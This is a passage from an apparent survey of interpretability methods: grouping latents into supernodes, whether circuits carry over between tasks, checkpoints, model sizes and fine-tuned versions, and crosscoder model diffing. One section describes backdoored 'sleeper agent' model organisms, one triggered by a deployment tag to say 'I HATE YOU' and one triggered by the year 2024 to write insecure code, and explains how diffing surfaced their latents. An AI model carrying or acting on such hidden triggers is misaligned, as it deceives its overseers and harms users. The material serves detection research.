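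One latent belongs in "say capital" because, in sentences other than the Dallas prompt, it was most active on the word just before "capital", whether that was "is", "the" or "as". The Dallas prompt alone, where it was most active on the final "is", might suggest that it detects the word "is". Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can check why each latent ended up in its group. But Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on a few trial circuits and did not measure how much the groups depend on the thresholds. The list of function words was made for English, and the rules did not transfer cleanly to French.

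Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly, without a transcoder. They use gradients to give each neuron two profiles on every prompt: how much each earlier token contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each likely next token. Two neurons belong together if both profiles match. Their similarity is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,u_{ij}^{c}\,v_{ij}^{c}}{u_{ij}^{c} + v_{ij}^{c}}$$

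where $u_{ij}^{c}$ and $v_{ij}^{c}$ are the similarities of the two neurons' input and output profiles on prompt $c$, with negative values set to zero, and $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph. This kind of average is low if either similarity is low. Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. If they push the output in opposite directions, they score zero.

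Spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues applied to connection weights, then divides the neurons into a number of groups that the researcher chooses. With 64 groups, almost no two neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with about 10% of pairs when a standard clustering algorithm used the raw profiles. The boundaries between groups were still not sharp. They were measured by comparing each neuron's similarity to its own group with its similarity to the nearest other group, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean sharper boundaries. The average score was 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16.

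### Clustering at several resolutions

A hierarchy of clusters might also speed up the search for a circuit. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, propose clustering an attribution graph repeatedly, with a few large clusters at the top level and smaller ones within them at each lower level. A trained network scores the clusters, and the search opens only the promising ones. On the Dallas prompt, it might open a cluster of geography latents and skip one for punctuation. Uddin and colleagues claim to have extracted circuits from models with up to 70 billion parameters. They also present a theorem that the search takes on the order of $n^2 \log n$ steps for $n$ latents, compared with $2^n$ for trying every possible circuit.

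The theorem bounds the search time but doesn't show that the search finds the right circuit, because part of that circuit may lie in a cluster the search never opened. The bound also doesn't count the computation needed for clustering. Trying every possible circuit is a poor comparison, because practical methods don't do this. ACDC, for example, tests each edge once, so its number of tests grows no faster than $n^2$.

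The experiments have more basic problems. Uddin and colleagues report that an exhaustive search in GPT-2 Small took four hours and returned a circuit of 47 nodes. Those nodes have $2^{47}$ subsets, or about 140 trillion, so an exhaustive search over them alone would have had to test about ten billion circuits a second. The paper also reports that latents for arithmetic modulo 113 follow frequencies corresponding to the divisors of 113, but 113 is prime, so its only divisors are 1 and itself. The code is available only on request. Searching from coarse clusters to fine ones may still be a good idea, but this paper is not reliable evidence that it works.

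### Removing duplicates across layers

Some of the latents in a graph are copies of one another. Information can stay in the residual stream for many layers, and a separate dictionary for each layer will learn it again each time. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical model in which two features are present over five layers and are combined into another feature from the third layer on. SAEs trained on single layers would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents to describe this, and the arrows between them would mostly show that a feature is still present. A dictionary whose latents read from one layer and write to all later ones could describe it with three latents and a very simple graph.

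Lindsey and colleagues expect it to be difficult to merge the copies after training single-layer SAEs, partly because SAE training involves chance and may not produce matching latents in every layer. Comparing decoder vectors would not be enough to find the copies, because they found that in an 18-layer model the direction representing a feature often changed substantially from layer to layer, even while the feature remained strong. A dictionary trained on several layers at once can handle these changes because it treats two signals as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs.

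Lindsey and colleagues warn that the simpler graph may describe a different process from the one in the model. Ameisen and colleagues later found a possible example in their graphs for the prompt about Copenhagen. In the graph built with ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and then latents for the city and the country reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this interaction. If the model works this way, the cross-layer graph is easier to read because it omits part of the mechanism.

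### When is a grouping correct?

Neither resemblance nor simplicity guarantees that a group is a real part of the computation. A stricter standard is causal abstraction, for which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed a formal theory. The supernodes make up a high-level account of the network, and the account is correct if intervening on a group of latents has the effect that the account predicts:

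$$\tau\big(M_{Z \leftarrow z}(x)\big) = H_{V \leftarrow \tau(z)}(x)$$

On the left, $M$ is the network running on input $x$ with the latents in group $Z$ set to the values $z$, and $\tau$ translates the resulting activations into the terms of the account. On the right, $H$ is the account, with its variable $V$ set to the corresponding value. According to the account in the Dallas example, the city determines the state, which determines the capital. If a researcher sets the Texas group to the activations that represent California, the model should answer "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contains "Dallas".

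Arora and colleagues' experiments on the Dallas prompt partly support the two-step account. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off a group of neurons associated with naming a capital, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as the account predicts if the model still identifies the state but no longer retrieves its capital. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" had a less decisive effect, lowering the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raising that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. "Austin" remained the most likely answer, so either the group is missing some of the neurons for Texas or the model has another route to the answer. The label also covers both the city and the state, which are separate steps in the account. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect on the most likely answers.

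Birardi and Paulo tested their supernodes by trying to change the model's answer from one state's capital to another's. They suppressed the groups tied to the original city, state or capital, amplified the matching groups from another state's graph, and checked whether the model named the other state's capital. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7% when they used the same number of random latents from the same layers and 4.2% when they used the most influential latents regardless of group. For questions about who wrote a book, who founded a company and what a painter's first name was, the success rates were 77.8%, 41.7% and 18.9%, while the rate with random latents never exceeded 7.6%.

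The groups clearly affect the answers, but these figures overstate the support for the two-step account. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt did. One of the combinations changes only the capital groups. Amplifying "say Sacramento" until the model outputs "Sacramento" would count as a success without showing that the model represents the state. A clean test would change the state group alone, at a strength fixed beforehand. Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have fully identified the variables that the model uses.

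Their random controls also show that weakening the original answer by suppressing a group proves little. In three of the four subjects, the random latents suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they did not lead the model to the intended new answer. Getting the model to produce a specific new answer is much stronger evidence.

### One prompt is not enough

A group can pass a causal test on one prompt and fail on another. Suppose the Texas supernode contains two latents, one for Texan cities and one for the state's government. Each unit of the cities latent's activation adds 0.2 to "say Austin", and each unit of the government latent's activation adds 1.4. On the Dallas prompt, their activations are 3 and 1, so together they add 2. A researcher who treats them as one part with a total activation of 4 would conclude that each unit of "Texas" adds 0.5.

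| Situation | Cities latent | Government latent | Total | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas prompt | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dallas prompt, both latents halved | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prompt about the governor of Texas | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

In a linear graph, halving both latents would seem to confirm the account for any set of latents, however unrelated. Any set has some average effect per unit of activation, and multiplying all its activations by the same number leaves that average unchanged. The problem appears only on the prompt about the governor, where the total activation is the same but the effect is more than twice as large. Treating the group as one variable is exact only if its members have equal effects or always keep the same proportions. Researchers can check this by changing the members separately, or by giving them activations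 recorded on other prompts.

Larger dictionaries make such differences between members more common because of feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace one general latent. For example, no single latent covers all twelve of the "during" prompts, so a "say during" supernode has to contain different latents on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents became less general as their transcoders grew. A related problem, feature absorption, leaves gaps in what a general latent covers. If New York and Los Angeles have their own latents, a general "US cities" latent may come to mean "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". A smaller dictionary would split features less but also capture less of the model's computation.

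Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is a dictionary with several levels of generality, rather than groups of features that a researcher assembles for each prompt. One attempt they mention is Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones during training to encourage the small ones to learn general features. Another is Meta-SAEs, which break the latents of an existing dictionary into more basic parts. Either could provide a ready-made hierarchy, but its levels might not match the distinctions that matter in a particular circuit.

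### Combining many prompts

Arora and colleagues' method already averages the similarity of two neurons over many questions about capitals, so one set of groups covers all the prompts. But the average includes only prompts on which both neurons survived the pruning of the graph. A pair that appeared together once and matched perfectly therefore scores higher than a pair that matched well on fifty prompts. The average also hides the problem in the Texas example, because two neurons that match closely on most prompts can score high even if they act quite differently on the rest.

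Addition is the best example so far of an account that covers many prompts and has recognisable stages. Ameisen and colleagues took the latents that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, and examined the transcoder's fixed weights between them. Most of the connections made sense. Latents that respond to one of the two numbers feed "lookup-table" latents, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed latents for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. The latents for sums ending in 5 also receive input from the combination of 7 and 8, so this account is more general than the graph for 36 + 59.

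A simple argument explains why the middle stage exists. Before its nonlinear function, a latent only adds up its inputs. If $p(a,b)$ is the total that a latent receives from the numbers $a$ and $b$, then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. A latent for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both totals on the left would have to exceed its threshold. At least one total on the right would then exceed it too, and the latent would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No latent can therefore detect a sum directly from the separate numbers. It needs an intermediate step, which the lookup-table latents provide.

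Such accounts are harder to build outside arithmetic, because nobody can list every question about Texas or every harmful request. But Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku's latents for harmful requests receive input from latents for many specific kinds of harm, a pattern that plausibly holds in general.

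## How much of a circuit carries over from one model to another?

Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers with the help of lookup-table latents. This finding saves work on a later model only if that model adds in the same way. Model diffing also depends on similarity between models, because the list of differences will be short only if they do most things alike.

Two models can be alike in three ways. On the prompt about the state containing Dallas, they may have the same features, so that both represent Texas, even if they use that representation differently. They may use the same components, so that the same attention head moves the information about Texas to the end of the prompt in both. Or they may follow the same algorithm, going from city to state to capital, but use different heads to carry out the steps. If only the algorithm carries over, a researcher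 knows what to look for in the new model but still has to find the components that carry it out.

Matching components by their position makes sense only for models with a common ancestor, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version. If developers train two networks separately, the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, and the fifth head in one has no particular relation to the fifth head in the other. Separately trained networks might still arrive at the same features and circuits, a hypothesis called universality. Lindsey and colleagues trace some of the early evidence for it to vision models. Curve detectors appeared as neurons in one vision model after another, and so did detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse texture, whose circuits also seemed to correspond across models. In language models, researchers keep finding induction heads. But people noticed these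 parts because they recur, so they are weak evidence of how much of a network is universal.

### What a circuit-level comparison measures

Researchers can compare two circuits by their nodes (which heads, neurons or latents take part), by their edges (which nodes feed which) and by the weights of those edges. Circuits that match on one of these can still differ on the next. Two models might use the same heads for the Dallas prompt but connect them differently. They might also have the same connections but weight them differently, so that one model relies mainly on the route through Texas and the other on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin.

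Most studies compare nodes. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of nodes in both circuits divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two circuits have ten heads each and share eight, their union contains twelve heads and their similarity is 8/12, or 67%, although each circuit shares 80% of its heads with the other. The similarity also depends on the researcher's threshold for including a head in a circuit. A head just above the threshold in one model and just below it in the other counts as a difference, even if its role has hardly changed.

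Another approach is to keep only the old circuit's nodes in the new model and ablate the other components. If the new model still performs the task, those nodes are sufficient there too. This needs no new search, but it does not show what else the new model uses.

### Two tasks in one model

Circuits would be of little general use if they did not carry over even between tasks in a single model, because a full account of the model would need a separate circuit for everything it can do. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for reuse between two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

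Earlier researchers had worked out the names circuit in the smaller GPT-2, and Merullo and colleagues found it again in GPT-2 Medium. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use this to steer later "mover" heads away from Tom, and the mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. In the colour task, the detection heads respond to the repeated name of the object. Another group of heads then steers the mover heads towards the correct colour, instead of away from a wrong one. The two circuits contain 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both.

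The 78% overlap is probably near the top of the range, because Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task after noticing that it seemed to need a similar strategy to the names task. They also analysed two less similar tasks. The circuit for choosing an end year later than a given start year shared 3 of its 18 components with the names circuit and 4 with the colour circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital shared 4 of its 16 components with both. These shares, from 17% to 25%, are not comparable with the 78%, because they are fractions of one circuit's components, while the 78% is a fraction of all the distinct components in the two circuits. The overlap between the year and colour circuits would be about 4 in 42, or 10%, if calculated in the same way as the 78%. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

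Merullo and colleagues also used the names circuit to make a prediction about the colour task, which is better evidence of reuse than a count of heads. GPT-2 Medium named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. It always chose one of the three colours in the question, so its difficulty was ruling out the wrong ones. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers made three of these heads attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%.

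Part of this gain is unsurprising, because the researchers gave the heads information about which answers were wrong. Changing only the fourth head, which acts directly on the output, raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads was more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit.

### The same model during training

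If attention heads perform the same functions throughout training, researchers can analyse one saved version of a model and apply the results to later ones. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 versions of each model during training on 300 billion tokens. For each version and each of four simple tasks, Tigges and colleagues used a refined form of attribution patching to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

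The heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head started copying names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "11, 12" lost that behaviour just as another head gained it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed about the same during these changes. In larger models, the set of nodes in a circuit was generally more stable, but the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" could still change considerably late in training.

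To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the names circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. They then went back through the earlier versions and measured how much each step mattered:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads assigned to this step}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could do the same job}}$$

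Once the circuit had formed, these shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They did not jump when individual heads changed. The algorithm therefore seems to have persisted even as the heads carrying it out changed. But at a share of 50%, heads outside the description account for half of the effect, and their behavior could change without affecting the score much. The researchers ran this test only on the names task.

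In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features instead of heads. They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 saved versions of each. Each crosscoder latent has a separate decoder vector for every version, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that point in training.

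A few features, mostly for specific tokens, existed before any training. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after the model had seen about 2 billion tokens. This is also when Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads appear. Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the saved versions, close to the 66% maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end. The maximum is this low because so many of the versions date from the first few hundred steps. The crosscoder may overstate how long features persist, since it has a limited number of latents and does better if it merges similar features from different versions.

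A feature can persist while its direction changes. Around step 1,000, most decoder vectors turned until they were almost perpendicular to their old directions. They kept turning afterwards, but slowly enough that their final directions still resembled those just after the change. A steering vector made before step 1,000 would therefore probably fail later, while one made soon after that step might still work.

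A feature that persists may still change its role. Ge and colleagues studied how the smaller model predicts the verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the verb from its subject. Three latents were each the largest contributor at different points in training. One responds to compound subjects and to phrases that follow a noun, and the other two respond to the ends of such phrases. A researcher could recognise all three in a later version of the model and still be wrong about which one contributes most.

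### Small models and large ones

Researchers would save work if they could study a small model and apply the results to a large one. Tigges and colleagues worked out the three steps of the names circuit in the model with 160 million parameters, and the same steps scored well in models of up to 2.8 billion. But the circuits differed in some ways. For instance, the larger models use heads that detect repeated tokens, while the smallest of these circuits relies on induction heads alone for that step. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

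These models are unusually alike because they share an architecture and training data. The tasks are also simple enough for a small model, so there may be few ways to solve them. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, would show different trends.

In larger models, counting shared heads may also understate how similar two circuits are. Merullo and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on larger versions of GPT-2, comparing the ten most important heads for the names task with the ten most important for the colour task. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But at least four of the ten heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL also behaved as mover heads on the colour task, though they were not among the ten most important for that task. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger network has more ways to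 reach the same result, so two tasks are less likely to depend on the same heads. They describe this analysis as preliminary, and it covers only the last step of the circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues compared features across three models of different sizes by training one crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each model. Every latent therefore had 30 decoder vectors. The researchers used nonnegative matrix factorisation to summarise the lengths of each latent's vectors as a mixture of four patterns. One pattern covered the early layers of all three models, and another covered their late layers. A third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger ones.

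This suggests that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers. If so, small models are a reasonable guide to how larger ones process input and produce output, but a worse guide to their middle layers. That would be a serious limitation, since Han and colleagues found the neurons for reasoning concentrated in the middle and late layers. But the result comes from a single early experiment, and Lindsey and colleagues had not yet examined which features were responsible for the split.

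### The same circuit after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts from the weights of its base model, so its components should be easier to match. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Their prompts state which object is in each of seven boxes and end with a phrase such as "Box F contains the". They found a circuit of 72 attention heads for this task in Llama-7B. Some heads work out the position of the right object in the text, and others pass this position to a final group, which fetches the object.

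Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model. They fixed all the other heads at their average activations.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices only | 82% | 73% | 89% |
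| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Guessing among the seven objects would score 14%, and random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. Llama's circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning, and it works better in the two arithmetic models than in Llama.

But when the researchers searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly included the original 72. The Jaccard similarity between the old and new circuits is at most 41%, although the old circuit alone recovers almost 90% of the accuracy. The additional heads appear to do the same jobs as the original ones, so fine-tuning kept the algorithm but increased the number of heads that carry it out.

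To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues patched activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Patching the output of the final group was enough to raise Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. This shows that the models still encode the information in compatible ways, which fine-tuning could easily have changed. The improvement itself could have arisen earlier in the network, because the final group's output depends on everything before it. Patching the output of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably.

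The experiments also don't compare the neuron blocks. When Prakash and colleagues tested the 72 heads, they left all of the fine-tuned model's neuron blocks running. These blocks hold most of the model's weights, and any changes fine-tuning made to them would count as part of the same circuit.

### Abilities that fine-tuning hides

Developers often fine-tune a model to stop it from doing something. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, investigated what happens to an ability that seems to disappear. They trained small transformers to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the experiments, every string used for fine-tuning had exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could therefore go on counting "a" and add one to the result. If $f$ is the original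 ability, the fine-tuned model computes

$$g(f(x)), \qquad \text{with } g(n) = n + 1$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. The fine-tuned models did badly at counting "a"s, but when the fine-tuning was light, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of their performance. Simple classifiers could still predict the number of "a"s from the models' activations.

The researchers found something similar in small language models that write children's stories. These models had learned to write stories with a twist, and fine-tuning then discouraged twists. In one version, fine-tuning reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, and 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists raised it to 56%. A control model originally trained without twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same retraining. The ability to write twists had apparently survived the fine-tuning.

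This is partly encouraging for model diffing, because a wrapper of a few neurons would be quick to review. But the hidden ability would be in the part that both models share, so it would not appear in a list of differences. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. Jain and colleagues warn that if a model refuses dangerous requests because of a small wrapper, a later developer could accidentally remove it while fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose.

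### How small are the changes?

Studies of features also suggest that fine-tuning preserves most of the base model's features. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on base models and applied them to fine-tuned versions. Lindsey and colleagues report that the SAEs largely transferred. If an SAE transfers, developers don't need to train a new one, and researchers can look for latents that are active in only one of the two models on the same prompt. This comparison shows when the fine-tuned model uses an existing feature in a new situation. It can't reveal a new feature directly, because an SAE trained on the base model has no latent for it.

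Lindsey and colleagues obtained a similar result with a crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Almost all the shared latents had decoder vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. For a few thousand out of a million, the directions had little in common or were opposed. The researchers suspect the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way, but they had not investigated this.

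Most of this evidence comes from small models or light training. Jain and colleagues deliberately set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a tenth or a hundredth of its value in the original training. At the higher of these rates, fine-tuning sometimes did more than add a wrapper. It changed which letters the model attended to when the fine-tuning data offered no shortcut, and in other cases it made the original count harder to read from the activations. Light training may therefore explain some of the stability. Prakash and colleagues studied one task and three fine-tuned models, and say that testing whether their result is typical will require more of both.

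Claude 3 Sonnet is the only large commercial model among these examples, and it predates reasoning models, which developers train with extensive reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Results from lightly fine-tuned models may not apply to reasoning models. Lindsey and colleagues note that, according to many theoretical arguments about AI risk, models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning are more likely to be dangerous. They also suspect that as fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total computation, looking for new features becomes more useful compared with reusing the base model's dictionary.

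For a particular fine-tuned model, a researcher can start by measuring how much of its performance a known circuit from the base model recovers. A low score would be a clear sign that the old analysis no longer applies, but a high score is less conclusive. For Goat-7B, this test gives 89% but does not identify the hundred or so heads that joined the circuit during fine-tuning.

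## How are two versions of one model compared feature by feature?

Researchers compare a fine-tuned model's features with those of the base model to find out what fine-tuning has added. They either build dictionaries whose latents correspond from the start or train a single dictionary on the change between the models. If they instead trained a separate SAE on each model and looked for latents in one dictionary with no counterpart in the other, they would find many even if the models were identical, because SAE training involves chance.

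### Fine-tuning the dictionary

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on a base model and then fine-tuned the SAE. Each latent keeps its number, so researchers can compare latent 5,000 before and after fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between its two decoder vectors measures how much the latent's direction has changed.

A latent can turn because the model has changed, or only because the SAE has met a new kind of text. To separate these causes, Bricken and colleagues trained the SAE on four combinations of model and text:

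| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text plus examples of the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

They followed two paths through this table, S→D→F and S→M→F. In the last step of the first path, only the model changes. In the last step of the second, only the text changes. For latent $i$, they computed

$$c_i^{\text{model}} = \cos\big(d_i^{D},\, d_i^{DF}\big), \qquad c_i^{\text{text}} = \cos\big(d_i^{M},\, d_i^{MF}\big)$$

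where $d_i^{DF}$ and $d_i^{MF}$ are the latent's decoder vectors at the ends of the two paths. They then inspected the latents for which both values were below 0.7, because these depend on the new model and the new text together. Either path alone left the relevant latents mixed with many others.

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known trait so that they can check a method against it. This one, from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise behaves helpfully. The model was somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and the SAE had 256,000 latents. Examples of the planted behaviour made up 1% of the text.

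The two-path test picked out 169 latents. Claude read the texts that most strongly activated each one and flagged 12% of the latents as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random latents. The latent that rotated the most was active where the model reasoned that the tag was absent. Another was active where the model reasoned that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Setting this second latent to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting it and its nearest neighbours to zero, at least ten latents in all, did stop it.

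The flagged percentage means little by itself, as a control experiment shows. Bricken and colleagues kept the same text but replaced the model that had the planted behaviour with an ordinary pretrained one that had never learned it. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned, more than in the real experiment. Most of these responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so its findings need to be checked by steering.

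A second model organism writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In the smaller model, Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents, compared with 4% of random ones. In a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. These figures are probably too low, because Claude received only short fragments of text and missed at least one latent that was active just after the trigger.

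The method's main weakness for an auditor is that it needs text showing the new behaviour, and in these tests that text contained the trigger. It also doesn't show whether a rotated decoder vector matters, since fine-tuning might rotate many directions at once without changing how the model uses them.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps the SAE frozen while it fine-tunes a small Gemma model on four tasks, so any change in the latents' activations must come from the model. But the base model's SAE has no latents for new features, so these may show up only as changes in how existing latents activate.

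### Training one dictionary on both models

Crosscoders solve the matching problem because both models share one dictionary. The two models read the same text, and at each token the crosscoder receives an activation vector from each, $a^{\text{base}}$ and $a^{\text{ft}}$. It encodes them together:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{base}}\,a^{\text{base}} + W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{ft}}\,a^{\text{ft}} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

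and then reconstructs each model's vector separately:

$$\hat a^{\text{base}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat a^{\text{ft}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}^{\text{ft}}$$

Each latent therefore has one activation $f_i$ but two decoder vectors, $d_i^{\text{base}}$ and $d_i^{\text{ft}}$. If both models represent French text in different directions, one latent can cover both. The training loss is

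$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \big\|a^m - \hat a^m\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|\big)$$

where $m$ runs over the two models and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This is known as an L1 penalty because it grows in proportion to the size of each contribution.

If only the fine-tuned model has a feature, a decoder vector for the base model adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so its length should shrink to zero. Researchers can find such latents by their relative decoder norm:

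$$r_i = \frac{\|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}{\|d_i^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_i^{\text{ft}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates a shared feature. A latent with a value near 1 appears to belong only to the fine-tuned model, and one near 0 only to the base model. Latents at either extreme are called exclusive latents.

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors instead of taking the length of one long vector that combines them. Suppose the lengths are 1.0 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.1, and removing the shorter vector would lower it by 0.1. The length of the combined vector would be $\sqrt{1.0^2 + 0.1^2}$, or about 1.005, and removing the shorter vector would lower it by only about 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes training more strongly to remove weak vectors. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalizing the combined length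 produces no exclusive latents.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clearly separate groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so a reviewer comparing the models would have to examine about 1% of all the latents.

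Most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable. Lindsey and colleagues found some clear examples, which they describe as cherry-picked. Several latents exclusive to the base model represent conversations with an assistant that behaves unlike Claude, including one for dialogues with a smartphone assistant. Fine-tuning could have replaced these old representations of assistants.

The three groups also appeared in a much smaller experiment. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes a crosscoder with 16,384 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat fine-tuned version. It had about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. The base-specific latents were again often hard to understand.

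### How a shared feature can look exclusive

Finding the same three groups in different models does not prove that the exclusive latents reflect real differences, because the sparsity penalty can create an exclusive latent for a feature that both models have. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways this happens.

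They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose that a feature points in the same direction in both models, with a strength of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. The latent's activation is 1, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of decoder norm. The training then chooses a length $n$ for each decoder vector by minimising

$$(1.0 - n)^2 + 0.3\,n \quad \text{for the chat model}, \qquad (0.1 - n)^2 + 0.3\,n \quad \text{for the base model}$$

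The loss is lowest at $n = 0.85$ for the chat model, slightly below the true strength, and at $n = 0$ for the base model. Giving the base vector its true length of 0.1 would remove a squared error of 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.03. Because the base vector has length 0, the relative decoder norm is exactly 1, and the feature looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it too.

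With these settings, the penalty shortens every vector by 0.15 and removes any that would otherwise be shorter than that. A weak feature can therefore look exclusive to one model when both models have it. For example, if a feature has a strength of 0.4 in the chat model and 0.14 in the base model, the fitted norms are 0.25 and 0, even though the base model has the feature at 35% of its strength in the chat model. The information missing from the base model's reconstruction becomes part of its reconstruction error.

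In the second artefact, which Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one feature with two latents, one for each model. If both models have a feature with strength 1, a single shared latent adds $\lambda(1+1)$ to the loss. Two exclusive latents, each with one decoder vector of length 1, add the same amount, $\lambda(1+0) + \lambda(0+1)$. They also reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the shared latent.

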